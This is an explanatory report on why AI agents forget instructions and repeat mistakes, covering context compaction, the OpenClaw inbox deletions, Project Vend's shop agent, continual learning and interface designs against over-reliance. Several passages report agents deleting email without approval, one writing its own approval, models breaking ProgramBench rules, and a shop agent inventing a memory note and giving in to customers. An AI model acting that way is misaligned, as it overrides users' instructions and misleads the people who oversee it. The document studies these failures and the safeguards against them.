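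The runs on the toy inbox are hardly evidence about a large one. The toy inbox presumably never filled the context window, so the instruction was still there in every run, and another 300 runs would not have exposed the problem. Yue's inference would have been much safer with a human assistant, since someone who asks before throwing out 50 letters will probably also ask before throwing out 5,000. But an agent can lose the instruction when there is too much text to fit in its context window.

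As with long documents, the test should have been as large as the real task. Yue could have filled a test account with as many worthless emails as her real inbox contained and let the agent run until after compaction.

### How compaction works

Most agents follow roughly the same steps, though the details differ. The figures for OpenClaw come from the late-2026 version of its documentation, *Compaction*, and the software may have worked differently in February.

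1. The software keeps track of the number of tokens in the window and starts compaction when the total approaches the limit. OpenClaw starts at 75% of the window or earlier, so a model with a window of 1 million tokens reaches this point at 750,000. Many other agents wait until the window is 90% to 95% full.
2. The software sends the older part of the session to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt that asks for a summary. If that part is very long, OpenClaw sends only about 40,000 tokens of it. The newest messages get half of this space and the user's older messages a quarter.
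3. The summary replaces the older messages in the window. OpenClaw keeps the most recent messages word for word. It also saves the full history on disk, but the model no longer works from it.
4. The agent continues from the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarises that summary together with the newer messages. An instruction missing from one summary will therefore usually be missing from the next, unless the user repeats it.

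*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that summaries of 100,000-token sessions were 182 times shorter on average, at about 550 tokens. A model that has to leave out more than 99% of the text will keep what it needs to continue, such as the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is why prohibitions disappear. An agent can keep working without the rule "don't delete anything yet", but it won't do the task correctly.

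Goals also appear more often in a session than prohibitions do. Nearly every message an agent writes while sorting email reflects that goal, but an agent that obeys a rule against deleting may never mention the rule. Wang and colleagues found that summaries were more likely to contain an instruction if the user had repeated it, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

An instruction's position also affects whether a summary keeps it. In one set of sessions where agents used tools, summaries by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, kept 36% of the instructions in the user's first message, 57% of those in the middle of the session and 80% of those in the last message. People tend to state such rules at the start, where they are most likely to be lost.

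A summary can lose the user's rules even when the summary prompt asks for them. OpenClaw uses a prompt called Pi, which has a section for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user". The 36% figure comes from tests with that prompt.

### An experiment with 460 emails

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce what Yue described. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool required no separate approval. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

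| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unapproved deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Most agents without the instruction still deleted nothing, possibly because the original request was only for suggestions. But in one session with deletions, the summary had changed that request into a task to delete promotional and spam email.

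The sample is smaller than it looks. The researchers ran 20 sessions up to compaction and continued each one five times, with phrases such as "Keep going" and "Continue". The count of zero before compaction comes from 20 runs, and the 25 sessions that kept the instruction came from only five summaries.

No group worked equally long without compaction, either. An agent that has covered more of the inbox may be more inclined to finish the job, so the longer session could have caused part of the rise from 0 to 30. The drop from 30 to 13 is better evidence that the missing instruction mattered, because both groups started from the same summaries and inbox.

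The remaining 13 sessions are worrying in a different way, because the instruction was in the user's first message after compaction. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

This experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but can't confirm it, because her agent may have used a different model and had different instructions in its files. It does support the point about small tests. The emails averaged about 340 tokens, so 100 of them would have used about a third of the tokens needed to trigger compaction. Anyone who tested this agent on an inbox that size would probably have seen no failures.

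Wang and colleagues also ran a broader test with 15 standing instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They inserted the instructions into long chats, sessions with tools and research sessions, and found that 17% survived compaction on average. That average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary, which kept almost nothing. Results for individual combinations ranged from 0% to 98%. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 98% of the instructions in research sessions but 6.7% in chats, so the average doesn't predict how many instructions a particular product will keep.

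The chats were also artificial. The researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as irrelevant to the last. Results were somewhat better, though still not good, with more natural material. In 126 coding sessions with instructions people had written, the best method kept 28.6% of them.

For six of the instructions, Wang and colleagues let the model respond freely and use tools. When the model worked from a summary, it followed the instruction in 31.8% of cases, hardly more than the 27.8% when it had never received the instruction. With the full session in its context window, it followed the instruction in only 73.4% of cases, since a model can also miss text that is present. When the researchers added the instruction after the summary, the model followed it in 99.7% of cases.

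### Lost rules and unchanged scores

Most of the models in those tests were small or open-weight. Salle and colleagues studied three of the stronger models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on tasks that took hours. In ProgramBench, a benchmark for building software, an agent must recreate a program it can run without seeing the source code. Three rules prohibit cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

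The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The models differed greatly:

| | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The first compaction removed about 31% of the rules, and later ones removed a smaller share on average. If each later one had independently removed 31% of the rules that remained, about 0.07 rules (3 × 0.69^10) would have been left after ten compactions. In fact, about one was left. Some rules evidently persist, probably because some models keep restating them once they are in a summary.

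The rise over time may also be less steep for any single model than it is in the averages. The models that lost the most rules also compacted most often, so they account for more of the late summaries. With the earliest trigger, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks, compared with 15 times for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

This loss was hardly visible in the scores. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so that some runs had many compactions and others few. This barely changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about 1 million tokens. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark when compaction came early.

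Scores can stay high because the agent saves its work in files. If a summary leaves out part of the program's design, the agent can open the code and find it again. The rule against using the internet appears only in the opening message, so the agent can't recover it from a file. The score is the number of tests the finished program passes, and an agent that breaks the rules by downloading the original source code may pass more of them. A developer who compares compaction methods by their scores could therefore choose one that loses every prohibition.

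When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to runs that broke a rule, scores fell as the number of compactions rose. Runs without compaction scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below it. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule for other reasons.

A more direct comparison found little harm from compaction. After a compaction, agents broke 23 of 3,940 rules missing from the latest summary (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 rules still in it (0.3%). With so few violations, the difference could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction, so compaction can't explain most of its cheating.

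These rates are far below the 30% in the inbox experiment, perhaps because a lost prohibition is most dangerous when the forbidden action is the obvious next step. An agent that has just listed hundreds of unwanted emails is one step away from deleting them, while an agent halfway through writing a program often doesn't need the internet.

The ProgramBench scores come from only two tasks and the count of missing rules from three, so Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, which contained 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in Wang's tests. Many of the instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of these. They lost 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to wait is among the kinds that summaries lose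 most often.

When a second model judged the same summaries, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact figures are uncertain. In both sets of judgments, instructions about what to build were lost least often.

### Keeping the instruction in the window

A user can avoid compaction by keeping sessions short. The 460 emails in Wang's experiment would fit into five sessions of about 31,000 tokens each, with the instruction repeated at the start of each. This takes some effort, and it doesn't suit tasks in which the agent has to compare everything at once.

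Emphasizing an instruction helps less. When the researchers introduced instructions with "This is an important constraint", the share that gpt-oss-120b kept in one set of sessions rose from 24% to 38%. They also added a sentence to another summary prompt to ask explicitly for every standing instruction. In long chats, this raised the share kept from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

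Storing instructions separately worked much better. In Wang's method, a small language model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction to a list, which the software adds to the summary after compaction. The method kept 90% to 95% of the instructions across the three kinds of session, and the agent followed 93% to 96% of those. It works because the small model reads one message at a time and doesn't have to fit an instruction into a summary of 100,000 tokens. A memory file can serve the same purpose if the software puts it back into the context window after compaction.

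As Wang and colleagues describe it, however, the small model adds instructions to the list but never removes them. If a user first writes "don't delete anything until I tell you to" and later approves the deletions, the old rule stays on the list, and the agent may refuse to delete anything. This error is safer than deleting too early, but users who often run into it might turn the list off.

As a safeguard, OpenClaw's summaries now keep a copy of the user's active request, even after repeated compactions. This would probably have preserved Yue's instruction, which she gave in the same message as the task. But OpenClaw's documentation describes exceptions. If the software can't produce a good summary, it uses the best one available and displays a warning. If the request for a summary times out, it can remove older messages without summarising them or showing a notice in the chat.

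Even a perfect list would leave the decision to the model. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions after the user had repeated the instruction. Even when the failure rate is small, the chance of at least one failure grows with each opportunity. If an agent has 20 opportunities to delete something and an independent 5% chance of breaking the rule each time, it will do so at least once in 64% of sessions.

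### Approval, permissions and a way to stop

Software outside the model can enforce the approval requirement. The agent proposes a list of emails to delete, the software shows the list to the user, and the deletion tool deletes only the emails she has approved. If compaction removes the instruction, the agent may try to delete emails too early, but the tool will reject the request. Such a tool would have blocked the unapproved deletions in all 30 sessions where they occurred.

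The user still has to read the list, which might take five minutes, at a cost of $5. If she spots 90% of the bad deletions, and 30% of sessions would otherwise contain one, the check is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $19. Three hundred separate requests for approval would probably work less well, because people who click "approve" that often are likely to stop reading.

Approval also has to cover every way of taking an action. Yue's agent worked through a command line, so a confirmation step on a delete button would not have stopped it. The software would also have to recognise commands that delete email and hold them for approval, which is harder because a command line offers many ways to do the same thing.

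Permissions set in the email account avoid this problem. An agent that only suggests deletions needs to read the inbox but not change it. If its login doesn't allow deletion, it can't delete email through any tool, whatever its context window contains. Once the user approves the list of deletions, she can delete the emails herself or grant the permission for a few minutes. This is less convenient for many people, who use an agent to avoid that kind of work. A compromise is to let the agent move email to the trash but not empty it.

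Limited permissions also protect against failures unrelated to compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions a software engineer, Chris Boyd, who gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. The agent sent more than 500 unrequested messages. If it had been able to draft messages but not send them, those messages would have remained drafts.

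A stop control is the last safeguard, so it has to work even when the model doesn't respond to the user's messages. A chat message only adds text to the context window. The model may ignore it, and the software may not add it until the current step is finished. A proper stop control ends the process, as Yue did at her computer. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation describes phrases that interrupt the agent, such as "stop" and "that's enough". If the software looks for an exact match, "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" may not have triggered the interruption. A button would be better, because someone watching her email disappear can't be expected to remember the right phrase.

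Even a good stop button helps only after the user notices the problem. If an agent trashes 100 emails a minute and the user takes three minutes to react, 300 emails are already in the trash. If Yue had been asleep, she would not have pressed the button.

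## An agent that ran a shop and repeated its mistakes

Yue's agent lost an instruction in the middle of one task. An agent that works for weeks also has to apply lessons from one task to the next. In 2025 Anthropic let a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent repeated some mistakes after staff had pointed them out and it had agreed to change.

The stakes were low, since the shop sold snacks and novelties to Anthropic employees and could lose only a modest amount of money. The case matters because the mechanism would be the same in an agent that handled prescriptions or insurance claims.

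### A month of shopkeeping

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how the company ran the shop with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7, instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, chat with customers on Slack, and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

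The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it did not make money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also sold tungsten cubes, which were popular with the staff, at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell below cost.

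Customers also talked the agent into providing many discount codes. One employee questioned why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that costs the shop $2.40 and has a list price of $3.00 sells for $2.25, so the shop loses 15 cents on almost every sale. The agent's reply began, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify prices and end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

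The report doesn't establish why. The decision may have dropped out of the context window without being recorded in a note, the agent may have made a note and not read it, or the decision may have been in the window and the model gave in anyway. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That tendency is in the weights, which the conversation about discounts did not change. A better note would solve a memory problem but might do little to counter a strong tendency to please whoever is asking.

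Either way, the agent's agreement was poor evidence that anything would change. A manager who checked less because the agent had agreed would have missed that the discounts came back.

### What improved the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up report from December, covers a second phase with better results. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. The agent could also create payment links to collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

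Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Customers then got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. With such a procedure, the agent can give a good quote even if it hasn't learned from its earlier mistakes.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price. Cash turned down over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

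Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A second opinion from the same model is a weak check, as was ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real.

The model, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals. But people made the main changes and did most of the learning in the report. They worked out what had gone wrong, then rewrote the instructions, added tools or switched to a newer model.

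### A manager without its handbook

Andon Labs opened a larger shop in San Francisco in 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna managed human staff and wrote their handbook. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

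One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's memory, and that the agent kept forgiving the lateness. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. The agent then recommended dismissal. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so the headlines about an AI firing a human are somewhat exaggerated. (The two articles disagree about the model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 according to The Star and Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to Stan.)

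The agent had responded to the lateness for months with warnings and extra training, but it was missing its own policy, which was apparently still in storage. A stored note has no effect until the software or the agent puts it back into the context window, and an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to search for it. This lapse favoured the employee, but forgetting a rule about sick leave could have led to someone losing their job.

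### Why developers leave the weights alone

An agent would rely less on notes if each correction changed its model's weights. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that fixes one answer can make others worse. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark described below, traces the finding to 1989 research on neural networks that learned one thing after another.

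Suppose a tiny model predicts delivery time in weeks by adding one weight if an item is imported and another if a local wholesaler has it in stock. Both weights are 1, so the model correctly predicts 2 weeks for an imported item in stock. Then an imported item that is not in stock takes 3 weeks, although the model predicted 1. Training on this case alone raises the import weight to 3 and leaves the other at 1, because the other weight played no part in the prediction. The model now gets the new case right but predicts 4 weeks for imported items in stock, which still take 2.

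Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both cases, and training would find them if it included the old case along with the new one. Including old cases in this way is called replay. It is harder with a large language model, because nobody can list everything the model can do and include an example of each. Researchers have also tried limiting how much important weights can change, or freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones.

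Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that every weight update also requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks, along with computing infrastructure for training. If a hospital's model learned from Monday's patients, Sunday's test results would no longer describe it. Testing only the corrected answer wouldn't be enough, because forgetting affects the model's other answers.

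A model that learned from its users could also learn the wrong things. Anthropic's employees tried to get Claudius to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. One later persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. If Claudius's weights had adjusted to whatever pleased customers, it would probably have learned to give bigger discounts. A medical chatbot that learned from patients' approval might learn to recommend antibiotics for colds. When many users share one model, a false correction from one could affect the advice the others get.

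### How the substitutes fail

A memory file lets an agent keep a lesson without changing its weights, and people can read and correct the file. It can fail because nobody wrote the lesson down, the software doesn't retrieve it, or the note is false. During its first month, Claudius claimed for a while to be a human who would deliver products in a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. An agent that reads such a note a month later can't tell it from a true one.

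Tablan and colleagues designed their memory system to reduce this risk. The agent can save a lesson only after the task is over and it has received feedback. If it failed and nobody told it the right answer, it can record only what to avoid.

Retrieval from a collection of documents helps with facts that someone has already written down, such as a firm's policies, but it doesn't make the model good at applying them. Tablan and colleagues used simulated banking tasks in which an agent has to find the rules in about 700 policy documents. They report that the strongest models in earlier work succeeded on around 25% of attempts. When the researchers put the necessary documents in the prompt, the best models still reached only about 40%, so better search could remove only a minority of the failures.

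Periodic retraining can correct an error in the weights, but users have to wait for it, and the developer may not know about the error they ran into. The new model may also be worse in some respects. In the Princeton test of legal citations, for example, GPT-5.1 did worse than an earlier model.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

A model's weights stay fixed between training runs, even when facts change. In 1984, the US Supreme Court held in *Chevron* that judges must accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts followed that rule until the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. A model whose training text ends before that date will describe *Chevron* as current law unless the newer decision is in its context window. A more recent model's training text includes the new decision, but also four decades of opinions and briefs that apply the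 old rule.

A lawyer who looks up *Chevron* will find it, because it is a real case, but she also has to check whether a later court overruled it. She is unlikely to see any sign of a problem in the model's wording, since everything in its training text supported the answer.

The same happens with medical guidelines. Suppose 5% of the recommendations in a specialty change each year, and a model's training text is 18 months old. About 7% of the recommendations it learned are then out of date (1 − 0.95^1.5), even if it learned them all perfectly. If a regulator has halved the maximum dose of a drug in the meantime, the model may give the old dose to every doctor who asks.

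Web search can fix this if the product uses it and finds the current guideline. Searching only when the model's confidence is low would miss many of these errors, because its confidence can be just as high for an outdated fact as for a current one. The product should therefore search routinely for doses and legal rules.

### When a learner overtakes a better beginner

A model that doesn't learn can still be the better choice. Suppose a new employee gets 10% of cases wrong when she first meets a certain kind of case, and 1% afterwards. A model gets 4% wrong every time. After *n* cases of that kind, the expected numbers of errors are:

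*employee* = 0.10 + 0.01 × (*n* − 1)

*model* = 0.04 × *n*

| Cases of the same kind | Employee's errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 4.00 |

After three cases of the same kind, the employee and the model have made the same number of errors, but after 100 the model has made almost four times as many. If the 100 cases instead consist of 50 kinds with two cases each, the employee makes 5.5 errors and the model still makes 4. On these figures, the model is the better choice for varied work that rarely repeats, and the employee is better for repetitive work, which people often assign to machines.

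The example assumes that the employee finds out about her errors and draws the right conclusion from them. The physicians who watched patients recover without a useless drug often failed to draw the right conclusion. The example also assumes that she stays. If a beginner replaces her after two cases of each kind, the model does better.

### One error or one correction for everyone

The model's errors also differ from those of a group of people because its users share them. Suppose 10,000 patients ask whether they can take two drugs together. If each asks a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, about 400 patients get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that gives them the same answer, and that answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, the average is still 400, but in any one case either all 10,000 patients get a wrong answer or none do.

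Asking a second copy of the model doesn't help much either, since every copy has the same gap in its weights. An error that repeats 10,000 times should be easier to notice than 400 scattered ones, but only if somebody collects the reports, because each patient sees a single answer.

On the other hand, one retraining can correct every copy of a model. If 1,000 offices each handle 100 cases of the same kind, then at the error rates above, new employees make 1,090 errors in total and a model that is never retrained makes 4,000. If the developer hears about the errors in the first ten cases at each office, and a retraining then cuts the model's error rate to 0.5%, the model's total drops to 850, fewer than the employees make. The employees at each office have to learn the lesson separately, and they make 100 errors across all the offices on the first case alone. This is a strong argument for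 models, but it depends on the developer finding the error quickly and the retraining not breaking something else.

Fixed weights also make testing worthwhile. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 representative cases, its error rate is probably below 1%. A regulator can certify that model for a defined use, and the test result remains informative while the weights, the instructions and the kinds of cases stay the same. A system that learned from every case would lose this advantage. Users also lose it when their provider replaces the model without asking them, and even an unchanged model can fail cases it once passed if the law or the guidelines change.

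### How much does it limit useful work?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models have not replaced more office work mainly because they do not learn from experience. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He argued that big companies had failed to transform their work with language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. He had spent probably over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast.

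The argument fits the shop, because Claudius's first month would have been forgivable for a trainee, who could have used the advice about discounts in the second. The argument applies less to tasks that need no knowledge of a particular workplace, such as solving a mathematical problem, where a model can do excellent work on its first attempt.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also said that AI companies were spending heavily on training models in advance to use browsers and Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But advance training could be worth the money even if models also learn on the job, because training a model once to use Excel benefits every copy of it. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take perhaps another 5 to 10 years, with partial versions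 arriving much sooner.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to the June essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was less sceptical about many of these points. Once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, he wrote, "that's it, it's done." In that case the user learns the lesson and stores it in a prompt or a tool, much as Anthropic did with its forced procedure. This works well for a task that stays the same, but it takes more work when each client or patient requires a different lesson, because someone has to notice each one and write it down.

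A long context window doesn't remove the need to select information, which is a problem for the more ambitious reply that long windows and good notes will be enough. Anthropic leaned towards that reply in its first report, where it expected better tools, more intelligent models and better handling of long contexts to fix many of the shop's failures. The second phase partly bore this out. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, producing a record of many millions of tokens. If the record were 5 million tokens long, a 1-million-token window would hold a fifth of it, and models already miss facts in shorter texts.

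Notes also suit some lessons better than others. "Don't offer staff discounts" fits in a line, but teaching an agent when to make an exception for a good customer may take dozens of examples. Many lessons in medicine and law fit in a line, such as a hospital's dosing rule or a judge's preferred format for filings. For these, a note that a person can read and delete is arguably safer than a change to the model's weights. The case for notes is much less convincing for skills that people learn by practice and can't fully describe.

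### Tests of learning from feedback in 2026

By late 2026 researchers had built several benchmarks to measure this. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists tests that use software repairs, forecasts of world events, database queries and strategic games. The tests present tasks in a sequence, so an agent can use what it learned from earlier ones.

*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a small early experiment that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro sequences of three related tasks. After each task, the model received feedback and updated its memory files. After two rounds, it did as well as, or better than, a model that criticised and rewrote each answer against the marking criteria but kept no notes. The experiment used 15 examples per model and simulated feedback, so it shows little more than that the method can work.

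Tablan and colleagues ran a larger test on the banking tasks. An agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times and could save lessons between attempts. When the open-weight model Mistral Large was told only whether each attempt was right or wrong, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as without memory. When it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. With corrections, the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

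The second figure includes the first attempts, when the memory was still empty. If Sonnet 5 was right on 24.8% of first attempts, it was right on about 45% of later ones. This is a large improvement, but after each failure the model had received the full solution before it faced the same task again. A human employee with the answer in her notes would probably do better. Some gains were also unstable. When Mistral Large learned from verdicts alone, it failed 12% of the time on the next attempt at a task it had just solved.

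The agents repeated the same tasks, so these results provide little evidence about whether a lesson carries over to a new case. The feedback was always correct, unlike most feedback at work. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, although they released their data.

One model's notes can also help another model, which gives notes some of the advantage of retraining. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it could read the notes from Sonnet 5's run, and Sonnet 5's rose by 6.6 points when it could read Mistral Large's. Tablan and colleagues cite other work in which an agent did worse with another model's notes than with none, so a firm should test shared notes before relying on them.

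*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for roles in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes and skills. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's agent software Claude Code, completed 47.7% of the assignments, compared with 33.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks.

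The 47.7% understates the best system's ability, because a failure on the first assignment counts as five failures. If the system had the same chance of passing every assignment it reached, that chance would be about 76%. A system that failed a quarter of its assignments would still need close supervision, as an employee would, especially since this one had detailed feedback after a failure and one chance to revise.

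Across 17 combinations of model and software, the feedback and second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain does not measure how much the agents learned for future work, because some of it may come from trying again, and passing an assignment also unlocks later ones that count towards the score. A firm can test whether its own agent learns by correcting a mistake, waiting until the conversation has left the context window, and then giving the agent a new case of the same kind.

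## Interface designs and legal duties meant to reduce misplaced trust

When an agent repeats a mistake, the person supervising it has to catch the mistake again. Designers have tried to help by delaying a model's answer, adding an explanation or sources, or putting a warning below the answer. EU law will also require that people can oversee certain AI systems effectively. A design can reduce over-reliance by making people reject more answers, right or wrong, so each experiment needs to measure both how many wrong answers people accepted and how many right ones they rejected.

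### Deciding first or waiting

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that push people to think before they use an AI's suggestion. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. In one forcing design, participants gave an answer before they saw the suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation, and one of these groups also saw a percentage when the AI's confidence was low.

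The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table gives the results for the first step, choosing what to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance at this step, though when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI. On the full decision, including the replacement, participants followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

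Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing designs made participants less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For the other three-quarters, the averages imply that participants chose correctly roughly 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once, and roughly 67% with forcing. That 5-point loss would cancel most of the 19-point gain on the questions the AI got wrong, because there were three times as many questions it got right.

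Users in this experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also reported less trust in the system and less willingness to use it, but these differences were not statistically significant. Later papers nonetheless often describe forcing as effective but unpopular.

### Questions and friction before a draft

A language model often produces a plan and a long draft, so a user who wants to decide first would have to write the document herself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead asked people questions about the model's plan before they judged its output. The 214 participants reviewed five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing or misplaced step. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to consider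 what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group had no questions.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The evidence for this is thin, because the group given these questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the group given the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts.

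In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered questions about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. The paper describes this as consistent with the raw accuracy ranking, but the same group came first in that ranking, so one of the two analyses may contain a mistake. The model also associates open-minded thinking with lower accuracy, which would make more sense if it had predicted errors instead of correct judgements. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the experiment is poor evidence that the questions either improve or reduce accuracy.

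Users rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted more faulty drafts than any other group.

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a delay that depended on the user's own work. In the experiment, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day workweek. One group could ask a chatbot for text from the start. A second group began with a chatbot that only guided them, and they could ask for text once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A third group got access at the same times as the second, regardless of what they had written. A fourth group had no AI.

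Text copied from the chatbot made up 27% of essays on average among people who had to contribute first, compared with 47% among those with immediate access. The delay itself may explain this difference, since the figure was 25% in the group with the timed delay. That group is a weak comparison, however, because Su and colleagues recruited it separately and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays before they got access.

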